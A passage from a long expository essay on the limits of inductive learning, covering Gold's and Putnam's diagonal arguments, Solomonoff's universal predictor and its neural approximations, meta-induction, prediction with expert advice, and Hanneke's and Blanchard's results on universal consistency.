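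Suppose the class contains a language whose only word is "ha", another whose only words are "ha" and "haha", and so on for every maximum length, plus the infinite language containing all of these words. A malicious teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses the first language, then repeats "haha" until it guesses the second, and so on. If the learner can learn every finite language, it must eventually make each of these guesses, so it never stops changing its guess. But the teacher eventually uses every word, so the learner has received a valid presentation of the infinite language and failed to learn it. Unlike Putnam's argument, this one doesn't depend on the learner being computable, so more computing power would not help.

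If the teacher also gives corrections, saying which strings are not in the language, the learner can guess the infinite language until it hears that some string is excluded. Gold found that with such information a learner can identify any context-sensitive language, which is a very broad class. From positive examples alone, no learner can identify every regular language, even though regular languages are among the simplest in the theory.

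Many cognitive scientists took this as evidence about how children learn language. According to the argument, as Johnson (2004) describes it, if children get no information about which sentences are wrong, something else must stop them from settling on too large a language, and that something is most plausibly innate and specific to language. The theorem does support the claim that a learner needs some restriction, but the restriction could be a general preference that also applies outside language. The theorem also requires the learner to succeed with every possible teacher, including a malicious one. A learner that assumes its examples are a fair sample of what people say can treat the long absence of a sentence as evidence against it.

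### Blum and Blum: specialists that cannot be merged

Specialist learners cannot always be combined into one learner that can learn everything they learn separately. Blum and Blum (1975) proved this in *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*. Their learner sees the terms of an infinite sequence of numbers, one at a time, and must eventually settle on a program that produces the whole sequence. They gave two classes of sequences that are each learnable, but no single computable learner can learn both.

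One class consists of the sequences that are all zeros from some point on. A learner for this class guesses "the numbers so far, then zeros" and is eventually right. In the other class, the first number of each sequence is the code number of a program that produces the whole sequence. A learner for this class reads the first number and guesses that program.

For any learner that can learn every sequence ending in endless zeros, we can write a program whose sequence it fails to learn. The program first outputs its own code number, which a standard theorem of computer science allows. It then adds zeros until the learner guesses a rule that makes the next number 0. This must happen eventually, because otherwise the learner would fail on the sequence that continues with zeros forever. At that point the program adds a 1, which refutes the guess, and starts adding zeros again. The learner therefore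 keeps making wrong guesses forever, even though the first number in the sequence identifies the program that produces it.

This is a weak argument against broad AI systems, though. Two predictors that always return an answer are easy to merge. An equal-weight mixture has a regret of at most −log₂(1/2), or one bit, against the better one. The specialist in self-describing sequences is hard to merge because, on a sequence outside its class, the program named by the first number may never answer, and no general test distinguishes a program that will never answer from one that is slow. Giving every component a time limit avoids this problem, but the system may then miss patterns that take too long to compute.

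### Legg: powerful predictors are complex

Legg asked whether a simple predictor could at least learn all the fairly simple sequences. A simple predictor can learn some complicated ones. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts 0 is right about every bit after the first million. But a program can generate a sequence that defeats any given predictor by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

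Legg constructs such a predictor by building in a single number, the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. The predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits, waits until that many have printed enough bits, and ignores the rest. Writing this number down takes roughly n bits, and no program can compute it for every n. A predictor this powerful therefore needs the right information as well as sufficient size, and it cannot get that information just by watching the sequence.

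Legg also shows that beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to that level. A short program could search through all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to a complexity of one million bits, then print that predictor. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor. But a predictor that powerful has no short description, so no such proof exists. For reasonable formal systems, Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

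He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same limits apply to machines that choose actions to earn rewards. The prediction about experiments has held up well, since developers learn what large models can do mostly by testing them. However, the theorem only rules out proofs that a predictor learns *everything* up to some high complexity, so weaker guarantees, such as the regret bound for mixtures, are still possible.

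### Probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic

Bits are a poor language for science. Critics often complained that Carnap's system covered only very simple languages, and Putnam took up this complaint in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956). Scientific hypotheses involve numbers, so a learner that reasons about them needs probabilities for sentences such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no program can compute such probabilities if they have to respect the logic of arithmetic.

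They start with a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Anyone who had these probabilities could tell which sentences are true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences, so no formula can define these probabilities, and therefore no program can compute them.

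Mercier and colleagues then relax the requirement, so that only *provable* sentences must have a probability of 1. They can then construct probabilities that a program approaches through a series of estimates, but the program never shows how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

They also prove that no program can calculate such probabilities outright. If one could, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. This would produce a consistent set of sentences that settles every question in arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

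A superintelligence that runs on a computer therefore can't give every theorem a probability of 1 while keeping all its probabilities consistent. It can still prove theorems, as mathematicians do despite the same limit. Mercier and colleagues suggest a much weaker requirement. An agent that has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B, but it needn't know every theorem in advance.

### Which environments could defeat a superintelligence?

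An alternating sequence defeats the rule of succession, and a blinking light produces one without being designed to defeat the rule. The sequence that defeats a weak learner may therefore be an ordinary pattern. A strong learner already handles the ordinary patterns, so any sequence that defeats it must be harder to compute.

Legg makes this precise with a fixed predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one that matches the data. It eventually learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps whenever n is large enough. To defeat it, a source must keep exceeding that limit. For 100 bits the limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. No practical source could do this indefinitely, but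 nobody could run the predictor either, because it needs far more steps than the source.

A real superintelligence would be much faster than Legg's predictor, so it would be easier to defeat. An opponent can defeat a learner by running it and outputting the opposite of each bit it predicts, which takes only slightly more computing power than the learner uses. The opponent also needs the learner's program and everything the learner has seen.

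The weather, proteins and distant stars do not change their behaviour to contradict a forecast. A superintelligence may still predict them badly because it has too little data or a poor prior, but Putnam's argument gives no reason to expect this.

A rival might have everything it needs to defeat a predictor. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a stolen copy of the opponent's program could win every round. The opponent's best defence is to choose by tossing a coin in private. Each player then wins half the rounds on average, but the opponent has given up on predicting anything. Keeping the program secret and having more computing power than the rival would also help.

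People can make a public forecast wrong without running the program that produced it. A person who reads a prediction that they will turn left can turn right. In a financial market, traders who learn that a trusted program predicts a price rise tomorrow will buy today, and the rise may be over before tomorrow. A forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions, but not when people are determined to do the opposite of whatever it publicly predicts.

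The most natural opponent of this kind is a copy of the same system, since copies share a program and run on similar hardware. One copy could defeat another if it also had the other's inputs and any random numbers it used. If both try to predict each other by full simulation, each simulation has to contain the other and neither ever finishes. A learner that considers only hypotheses simpler than itself has none that fully describes such an opponent. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning when none of the learner's hypotheses is true, is meant to solve this problem, among others.

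## Solomonoff's universal predictor

Putnam's proof does not rule out a predictor that learns every computable pattern, provided no computer has to run it. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, described one in 1964. It treats every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Its defenders regard it as the best possible predictor. Since 2024, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it.

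### Building the predictor

Take a universal machine that reads a program as a string of bits and prints bits as it goes. The predictor works in four steps:

1. List all the programs.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits.
3. After each observation, drop every program whose output disagrees with the data.
4. Give each possible next bit a probability in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it.

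The weight of a program is the chance of producing it by tossing coins, so a particular 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024. The weights can't add up to more than 1, because no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) repeats an old comparison in which a monkey at a computer produces Shakespeare sooner than a monkey at a typewriter, because it only has to hit a program that prints Shakespeare rather than every letter of the text.

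Suppose a machine had only four programs. The last four columns give each program's share of the weight that remains.

| Output | Length in bits | Weight | At the start | After 0 | After 010 | After 0101011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s forever | 2 | 1/4 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 repeated forever | 3 | 1/8 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 011 repeated forever | 4 | 1/16 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
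| 010101, then 1s forever | 6 | 1/64 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1 |

Before the first bit, the predictor gives a 1 a higher probability than a 0 because the shortest program prints only 1s. A 0 eliminates that program. After 010, the two remaining programs print the same bits until the seventh, where the predictor gives a 0 a probability of 0.89. If the seventh bit is a 1, only the longest program is left, and the predictor makes no more mistakes.

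The full predictor can also handle random data. Some programs begin with a short command to print whatever bits follow it. There is one such program for every possible run of coin tosses, and together they have the same weight as the command alone. The predictor's hypotheses therefore include "the source is a fair coin."

### How many mistakes it makes

The regret bound for mixtures, −log₂ w, applies here too. A program of L bits has a weight of 2^(−L), so the regret against it is at most L. In the toy example, the regret against the six-bit program is therefore at most 6. The actual regret is 4.9, because the four weights add up to less than 1 and the predictor scales them up.

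The same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a program of N bits produces the data, and the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts below 1 and never falls below 2^(−N), the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes fewer than N wrong guesses. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that generates an endless film. If the program takes up one megabyte, the predictor makes fewer than about eight million wrong guesses, although a high-definition film contains more than a billion bits of raw pixel data per second.

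For a random source, the aim is to match the true probabilities. Let p be the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 at some step, q the true probability, and K the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. Solomonoff proved a bound on the total squared error, averaged over the sequences that the source might produce:

expected sum of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ K × (ln 2)/2.

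For a 100-bit source, the total expected squared error is therefore at most about 35 over an endless sequence, so on average the predictor is off by 0.1 or more on fewer than 3,500 bits. (Grau-Moya and colleagues add up the errors for 0 and for 1, which doubles the total to 69.)

The errors can come at any time. If a source alternates between 0 and 1 for a million bits and then prints only 1s, the predictor will almost certainly be wrong at the switch, even after a long run of confident, correct predictions.

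### The case for it

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter concludes that "the problem of sequence prediction possesses a universally optimal solution". Ming Li and Paul Vitányi claim more cautiously, in a textbook quoted by Sterkenburg, that Solomonoff's approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues think it "arguably solved" that problem.

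The best argument for the predictor is that it rules out so few possibilities. Unlike the urn learner, which could never learn alternation, it gives every computable source a positive weight, so a bad prior can only delay it in learning such a source.

Two other arguments are weaker. Hutter points out that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but this is true of any mixture that gives every environment a positive weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that the predictor is the most data-efficient one on average over all computable environments. That average uses the predictor's own weights, and every Bayesian mixture does best on average under its own weights. The paper adds that the weighting is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles, but somebody still has to choose the machine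 that determines how long each program is.

### A computable source and a choice of machine

The error bound assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program fed with coin tosses could produce its data. *From AGI to ASI* describes the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources as widely accepted, but notes that Roger Penrose disagrees and has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that is not computable. Sterkenburg finds the computability assumption hard to evaluate. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption because it holds on every sequence, but it only compares the predictor with computable predictors.

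The other assumption is the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem applies to sources as it does to strings, so changing the machine alters the complexity of any source by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. If c is 1,000 bits, changing machines adds at most 1,000 to the limit on wrong guesses and about 350 to the limit on squared error.

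The constant can be much larger than that. For example, we can design a universal machine on which the predictor gets each of the first million bits of 010101… wrong:

- The program 0 prints a sequence that is wrong at the first bit.
- The program 10 prints one that is right at the first bit and wrong at the second.
- The program 110 prints one that first goes wrong at the third bit, and so on for a million programs.
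- Any program for an ordinary machine also works on this one if we put a million 1s in front of it.

At every step, the program that is about to predict wrongly outweighs all the other remaining programs combined, so the predictor makes the same prediction. After a million consecutive mistakes, it has eliminated all the special programs and predicts exactly as it would on the ordinary machine. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

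Nobody would choose this machine, but the guarantees apply to it as much as to any other, so they are no reason to reject it. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two machines give to a sequence "can be literally anything". For any two machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although on a computable sequence both converge to the correct bits.

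Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), who defend the predictor, concede in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that the constant can be large for short strings and can matter in practice. A constant of a million bits matters little to a system that has read trillions of words. But if that system has to predict the course of a new disease from the first twenty cases, its prediction may depend almost entirely on its prior, including whatever it learned from other diseases.

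### Why no computer can run it

We can estimate the total weight of the programs that print 010101 by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight once it has printed those bits. The estimate rises towards the true value, but we never find out how much is missing, because we can't know in general which of the programs still running will ever print 010101.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous around 1970. His class of hypotheses includes programs that stop printing at some point but keep running forever. A computer can list all the programs in this class, and the mixture over them also belongs to the class, so Putnam's argument does not apply to the theory up to this point.

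Solomonoff's predictor does not escape the diagonal argument once we ask for predictions. The probability that a 0 follows 010101 is the weight of the programs that print 0101010 divided by the weight of those that print 010101. We can only estimate both weights from below, so their ratio may rise or fall as the calculation goes on. The estimates eventually converge on the probability, but nobody can tell when they are close. Sterkenburg calls such a predictor limit-computable. Looking for a best predictor among all the limit-computable ones doesn't help, because the diagonal argument applies there too, and at every higher level.

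Because the predictor is limit-computable, a computer can approach the right answer. Sterkenburg argues that this isn't enough in practice, since anyone who uses the predictor has to stop calculating at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no program can make that decision, a computer can't carry out the procedure. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method. This seems right as a claim about methods that somebody could use.

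### Does the preference for simplicity do the work?

Sterkenburg doubts the common view that Solomonoff's predictor supports Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The predictor eventually learns every computable source because it gives each one a positive weight, and many other ways of assigning positive weights would have the same result.

He supports this with a theorem about the coin tosses that produce the programs. With a loaded coin, a long program made mostly of 1s can have more weight than a short one made mostly of 0s. Yet a loaded coin yields the same family of universal predictors as a fair one, as long as we may also change the machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues independently proved a similar result and used it to draw programs from a distribution that favoured interesting ones. This made such programs 137 times as common, without losing universality.

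Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, though. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of any given length, so any such learner must give nearly all long programs tiny weights. The short programs can still be ranked in any order, and that order determines what the learner learns quickly.

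Solomonoff suggested that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits on time and memory. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible". He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders answer the objection that the ideal predictor can't be computed by pointing to approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing out that predictors based on different machines agree in the long run. They can't give both answers, because two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run.

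### Training networks on random programs

The objection about approximations is weaker if researchers choose the machine in advance and then measure how well a system predicts. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, producing at most 256 symbols. They then trained neural networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time.

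The method relies on a known result about networks trained on sequences from many sources. Such a network minimises its average log loss if it weights the sources by Bayes' rule, given the symbols so far. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it infers the source from the input sequence. If the training sequences come from random programs, a perfect network would match Solomonoff's predictor, up to the limits on program length and running time.

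The clearest success came with simpler data, where the next bit depends on a limited number of earlier bits. A computer can calculate the ideal predictions for such data. Large Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, matched those predictions almost exactly after training on such sequences. So did large LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

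The evidence from random programs was weaker because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for them. The researchers instead used a loose upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, and all the networks had a lower loss than this limit. Transformers trained only on program outputs also did slightly better than guessing on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

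One test suggests that the networks had learned something narrower than the ideal method. When the sequences from the simpler sources grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed badly and the LSTMs got somewhat worse. The exact method works at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the Transformers failed because their training had not included such high position numbers.

### What later networks learned

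Bloem produced training data by passing random characters through randomly initialised LSTMs, often several times. Transformers trained on about 20 million of these sequences were then tested on predicting real text and code, which they had never seen. They did better than chance on every dataset. On English Wikipedia, a German book and program code, they also beat a simple statistical model that counts which characters follow which in the current passage.

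On most of the artificial datasets, however, the simple model did at least as well. In one of them, every six random bits are followed by the same six bits in reverse. A truly universal predictor would easily learn to get every second group of six right, but Bloem's networks didn't solve the task, and he calls "universal" a slight overstatement for his method. The random LSTMs seemed to provide better training data for text than the language from the 2024 experiments, perhaps because they suit text better or can do more computation in the same time. If the first explanation is correct, the choice of machine matters in practice as well as in theory.

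Large language models transfer better between kinds of data. A good predictor can be used to compress data, because probable symbols can be encoded in fewer bits. The review by Genewein and colleagues describes an experiment in which Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text, compressed images to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for PNG, an image format. It compressed audio to 21%, compared with 30% for FLAC, an audio format. A text-trained Transformer with 3.2 million parameters made the images more than twice as large. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small models did well on the kinds of data they were trained on but generally transferred poorly to others.

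The compression figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up about 140 times as much space as the gigabyte of data it compressed, so the model and the compressed data together are far longer than the original. The model's size matters less when it serves many purposes and is used on much more data, but Chinchilla still shows that a program can predict well without being short.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* nevertheless describes large pretrained models as among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's predictor so far. It acknowledges that the gap is still large and will never close completely, and reports that language models systematically depart from Bayes' rule in some tests. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison and proposes explicit searches for programs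 instead. Low loss alone can't settle the dispute, because a network could predict well without weighing programs by their length.

Rewarding a network for being simple may not be enough either. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) introduces a training objective that favours networks with short descriptions. On a test problem, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random start.

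Two projects from the autumn of 2026 take opposite approaches to the prior. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* uses programs for a minimal universal machine, to build in as little as possible about any particular subject. *Learning to Learn a Language* gives up this breadth. It trains on sequences that contain no language but have statistics like those of text, and the model has to work out everything about real language from the passage it is given. The second project deliberately chooses an inductive bias to suit the task, as Sterkenburg recommends.

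### Small average errors and rare environments

Any real system will only approximate the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that an approximation can be excellent on average and still fail badly in particular environments. Let η be the extra log loss of the approximation, averaged over environments with the ideal predictor's weights. The average extra squared error is then also at most about η. In a single environment whose shortest program has K bits, however, the extra error can be of the order of

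η × 2^K.

The proof uses opening sequences of bits that rarely occur. Suppose the ideal predictor gives one such opening a probability of one in a billion. An approximation could copy the ideal predictor everywhere except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next million bits. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the average loss, because the opening is so unlikely. In an environment that always starts with this opening, the approximation does no better than guessing for those million bits, even if the pattern is obvious.

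This makes the choice of machine more important. For the exact predictor, changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to the regret. For an approximation, Li and Teng's bound also contains a term that multiplies η by 4^c, where c is the invariance constant. If c is only ten bits, that factor is about a million. Real networks may do much better than the bound, but a low average loss can't rule out such failures.

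A superintelligence trained this way could therefore predict almost everything well and still learn very slowly in an environment that was rare in its training. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare environments a larger share of the training data. The guarantee for those environments then depends on their new share, but developers have to know in advance which environments will matter.

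## Methods that succeed whenever success is possible

Putnam's proof shows that no usable method can learn every computable pattern. But failing at a problem that no method can solve doesn't make a method worse than the others. This suggests a weaker goal, which is to find a method that succeeds whenever some method does. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction on similar grounds in the 1930s and 1940s, and computer scientists have since proved that some methods achieve versions of this goal.

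### Reichenbach's bet

Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable. According to Briesen's *In Defence of Science*, Reichenbach tried to prove the weaker claim that induction never does worse than any alternative and may do better.

Reichenbach's argument was about long-run frequencies. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn and wants to know what share will be white in the long run. His rule uses the share so far as the estimate, so 70 white balls in 100 draws give 0.7. If the share approaches a limit, then by definition the estimate eventually gets as close to it as we like and stays that close. If the share has no limit, no method can find one.

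One objection, which *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* raises, is that "eventually" may be far too late.

A method can also succeed where no limiting frequency exists. A light might be on for 2 minutes, off for 6, on for 18, off for 54, and so on. The share of time it has been on keeps swinging between about a quarter and three quarters, so the estimate from Reichenbach's rule never settles. But someone who always predicts "the same as the last minute" is wrong only when the light switches, which happens twelve times in the first million minutes.

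A defender of induction can reply that we would notice this method's success and start using it. That reply applies induction to methods instead of events.

### Meta-induction and expert advice

In what Gerhard Schurz calls meta-induction, the learner keeps a record of how well other forecasters have done and combines their predictions accordingly. The forecasters can be anything from physicists to fortune tellers. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), Schurz claims only that the method is optimal among the forecasters whose predictions the learner can see, because no method can be optimal among all possible forecasters.

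The simplest version copies the forecaster with the best record, and it can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster is wrong only on odd days and a second only on even days, and the learner copies the first when they are tied. The learner always copies the one who is about to be wrong, so it is wrong every day, while each forecaster is right half the time.

A weighted average avoids this. In computer science, the theory of prediction with expert advice studies such methods, and the standard one works as follows:

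1. Give each of the N forecasters, or experts, a weight of 1.
2. Predict the average of their predictions, in proportion to their weights.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and η sets how harsh the penalty is.

Here is the method on 010101, with three experts and a penalty that halves an expert's weight for each mistake.

| Next bit | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "01 repeated" | Probability given to the correct bit |
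|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.82 |

If all the later bits are 1s, "always 1" takes the lead after seven of them. An expert's weight never reaches zero, so an expert that starts badly can recover, unlike a hypothesis that Bayes' rule has eliminated.

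If T is the number of predictions and we choose η well, the learner's regret against the best expert is at most

√(T × ln N / 2).

The bound follows from a lower and an upper limit on the total weight. The total starts at N and never falls below the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL*) if that expert's total loss is L*. Each loss ℓ that the learner suffers multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Together these limits imply that the learner's regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives the bound.

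With three experts and 1,000 predictions, the regret is at most about 23, or 2.3% per prediction. After a million predictions, it is at most 0.07% per prediction. Increasing the number of experts from three to a million raises the limit for 1,000 predictions only from 23 to 83. The bound for universal mixtures doesn't grow with the number of predictions, but it applies to log loss. These bounds hold no matter how the outcomes are generated.

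But the guarantee covers only the experts in the pool. Suppose the sequence is 001 repeated forever. "Always 0" is right two thirds of the time and the other two experts do worse, so the learner ends up predicting 0 almost every time. It keeps getting every third bit wrong, although the pattern is obvious. Adding an expert for this pattern would help, but Putnam's argument implies that any usable pool leaves out some computable predictors.

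### Does this answer Hume?

Schurz thinks that it does. UC Irvine's *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), a summary of one of his talks, makes the same concession about reliability as Reichenbach, but claims that the mathematics justifies meta-induction as optimal. Schurz then argues that a meta-inductivist should favour science because scientific methods have so far predicted better than fortune tellers.

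Henderson (2023) finds no convincing argument for this second step. That doubt seems right, because the bound limits the learner's total loss and doesn't imply that the expert with the best record so far will stay the best. If bread stopped nourishing people tomorrow, the learner would make some mistakes and then shift its weight to whichever expert had predicted the change. Meta-induction therefore gives us a reason to follow science for now without giving us a reason to believe that the next loaf will nourish us.

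The pool of methods causes another difficulty because people keep inventing new ones. Sterkenburg (2018) argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still makes sense as the pool grows. Wolpert treats Schurz's result as one of his free lunches.

### Assuming only that learning is possible

The computer scientist Steve Hanneke did not rely on a pool. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), he reasons that anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, and asks whether a learner can succeed with that assumption alone.

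In his setting, inputs X₁, X₂, … arrive one after another, and an unknown function f gives each input its correct label, f(X). The function only has to be measurable, a technical condition that every function in practical use meets. A learner is *universally consistent* for a source of inputs if its average loss approaches zero for every such f. It is *optimistically universal* if it is universally consistent for every source for which some learner is.

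Some sources make learning impossible. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3, and so on, each number appears once, and the labels of the first six imply nothing about the label of 7. Hanneke's condition excludes such sources. Let μ(A) be the share of inputs that fall in a set A in the long run. (If the share keeps swinging, μ(A) is the highest level that it keeps coming back to.) Take any series of sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … in which each contains the next and no input belongs to all of them. The condition is that

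E[μ(A_k)] → 0 as k grows,

where E means the average over the randomness of the source. In words, sets that shrink to nothing must receive a share of the inputs that shrinks to nothing. Counting upwards violates this. If A_k contains the numbers from k upwards, every one of these sets eventually receives all the inputs.

Independent random numbers between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition, even though they almost certainly never repeat. As more numbers are drawn, the gaps between them shrink, so a new number eventually tends to have many close neighbours with the same label. Every source whose statistics stay the same over time also satisfies the condition, and so does the light with its lengthening periods.

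Hanneke's theory does not cover Putnam's sequences, because predicting a bit from its position means that the inputs are 1, 2, 3, and so on. The theory therefore does not solve the problem that Putnam posed to Carnap.

Whether one rule can be optimistically universal depends on what the learner sees after its training.

| Kind of learner | What it sees after training | Sources that allow learning | Does one rule work for all of them? |
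|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | nothing it may learn from | those that meet Hanneke's condition | no |
| Self-adaptive | new inputs without labels | the same ones | yes |
| Online | new inputs, and each label after predicting it | more sources | yes |

The negative answer holds for continuous inputs such as points on a line. Hanneke remarks that very few common learning methods adjust to the unlabelled inputs they receive in use, although the theory gives a good reason to.

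He also proves that no statistical test can reliably tell from the data whether a source allows learning. We have to assume that it does, so a weak form of Hume's problem remains.

### Blanchard's rule for online learning

Hanneke left the online case open and offered $5,000 to anyone who could settle whether an optimistically universal rule exists. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, found a simple one. The learner stores past inputs with their labels and gives each new input the label of the nearest stored one. It deletes a stored example after using it twice. Without the deletions, the method fails for some sources because a few misleading examples can be the nearest neighbour any number of times.

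Blanchard also proved exactly which sources allow online learning. However we divide the possible inputs into a list of regions, the number of regions that the first T inputs fall in, divided by T, must approach zero as T grows. So inputs can't keep falling in new regions at a steady rate. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, … meets this condition but not Hanneke's. Its first million terms contain only 1,414 different numbers, so a learner that remembers every label makes at most 1,414 mistakes on them. An inductive learner, whose training ends at some point, never receives the labels of numbers that first appear after that.

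These results assume that the loss from a single mistake has an upper limit. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) shows that without this limit, universal learning is possible only for sources that produce finitely many different inputs, and memorising is then enough.

### Restricting the possible functions

If we make a problem easier, it may no longer have a universal rule. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) gives the example of threshold functions, which label every number from some point upwards 1 and every lower number 0. For every source of inputs, some learner can learn all the thresholds, but no single learner can do this for every source.

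An opponent can defeat a learner by always asking about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie and tossing a coin for the answer. The learner is then wrong half the time. But someone who had the full list of questions in advance could work out the answers, because each question lies above or below the previous one depending on the previous answer. If f must be a threshold, this source therefore counts as learnable, and a universal rule has to learn from it. If f can be any function, the same source counts as unlearnable, and a universal rule doesn't have to. Optimistic universality is therefore a weaker property when few sources count as learnable.

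In a follow-up, *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) give the learner all the inputs in advance and allow infinitely many labels. They find that, depending on the class of functions, the number of mistakes either stops growing, grows like the logarithm of the number of predictions T, or can't in general be kept to a share of the predictions that shrinks toward zero. For the learnable classes, the learner can still achieve regret of roughly √T when no function in the class fits the labels exactly.

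### How long it can take

Universal consistency doesn't limit how long learning takes, and we can construct sources that make every learner as slow as we like. Suppose half of the mushrooms a forager finds belong to one group of kinds, a quarter to another, an eighth to a third, and so on. Within each group, all kinds are equally common, and coin tosses have already determined which are poisonous. A forager who remembers every kind will eventually make hardly any mistakes, but no forager can do better than guess about a new kind.

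If the largest group contains a billion kinds, the forager's error rate stays close to one half for the first ten million finds, and reducing it to a quarter takes billions of finds. We can make the next group as large as we like, so the next improvement can take arbitrarily long. For any timetable that ends with an error rate of zero, however slow, we can choose group sizes that make every learner fall behind it.

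*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the classic result for yes-or-no labels and independent random examples. A learner can guarantee success after a known number of examples, whatever their source, only if it restricts itself to a hypothesis class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise, because no such rule labels the lower of two numbers 1 and the higher 0.

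Outside such classes, learning may still be fast, but its speed can't be known in advance. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation (2026)* describes a setting in which no learner has a better worst-case guarantee than one that always answers one half. A suitable learner's error still falls almost exponentially in that setting, but the rate depends on the unknown source.

A superintelligence could include Blanchard's rule as one expert in its pool. This would add only a little to its regret, and it would eventually learn whatever that rule can learn. How soon it learned anything would still depend on its other experts, and therefore on its inductive bias.

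### When the learner acts

A learner that acts usually sees only the result of the action it chose. An online shop that recommends one product never finds out whether the customer would have bought another. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit problem. The context is what the shop knows about the customer, and the aim is to earn as much on average as any fixed policy for choosing products.

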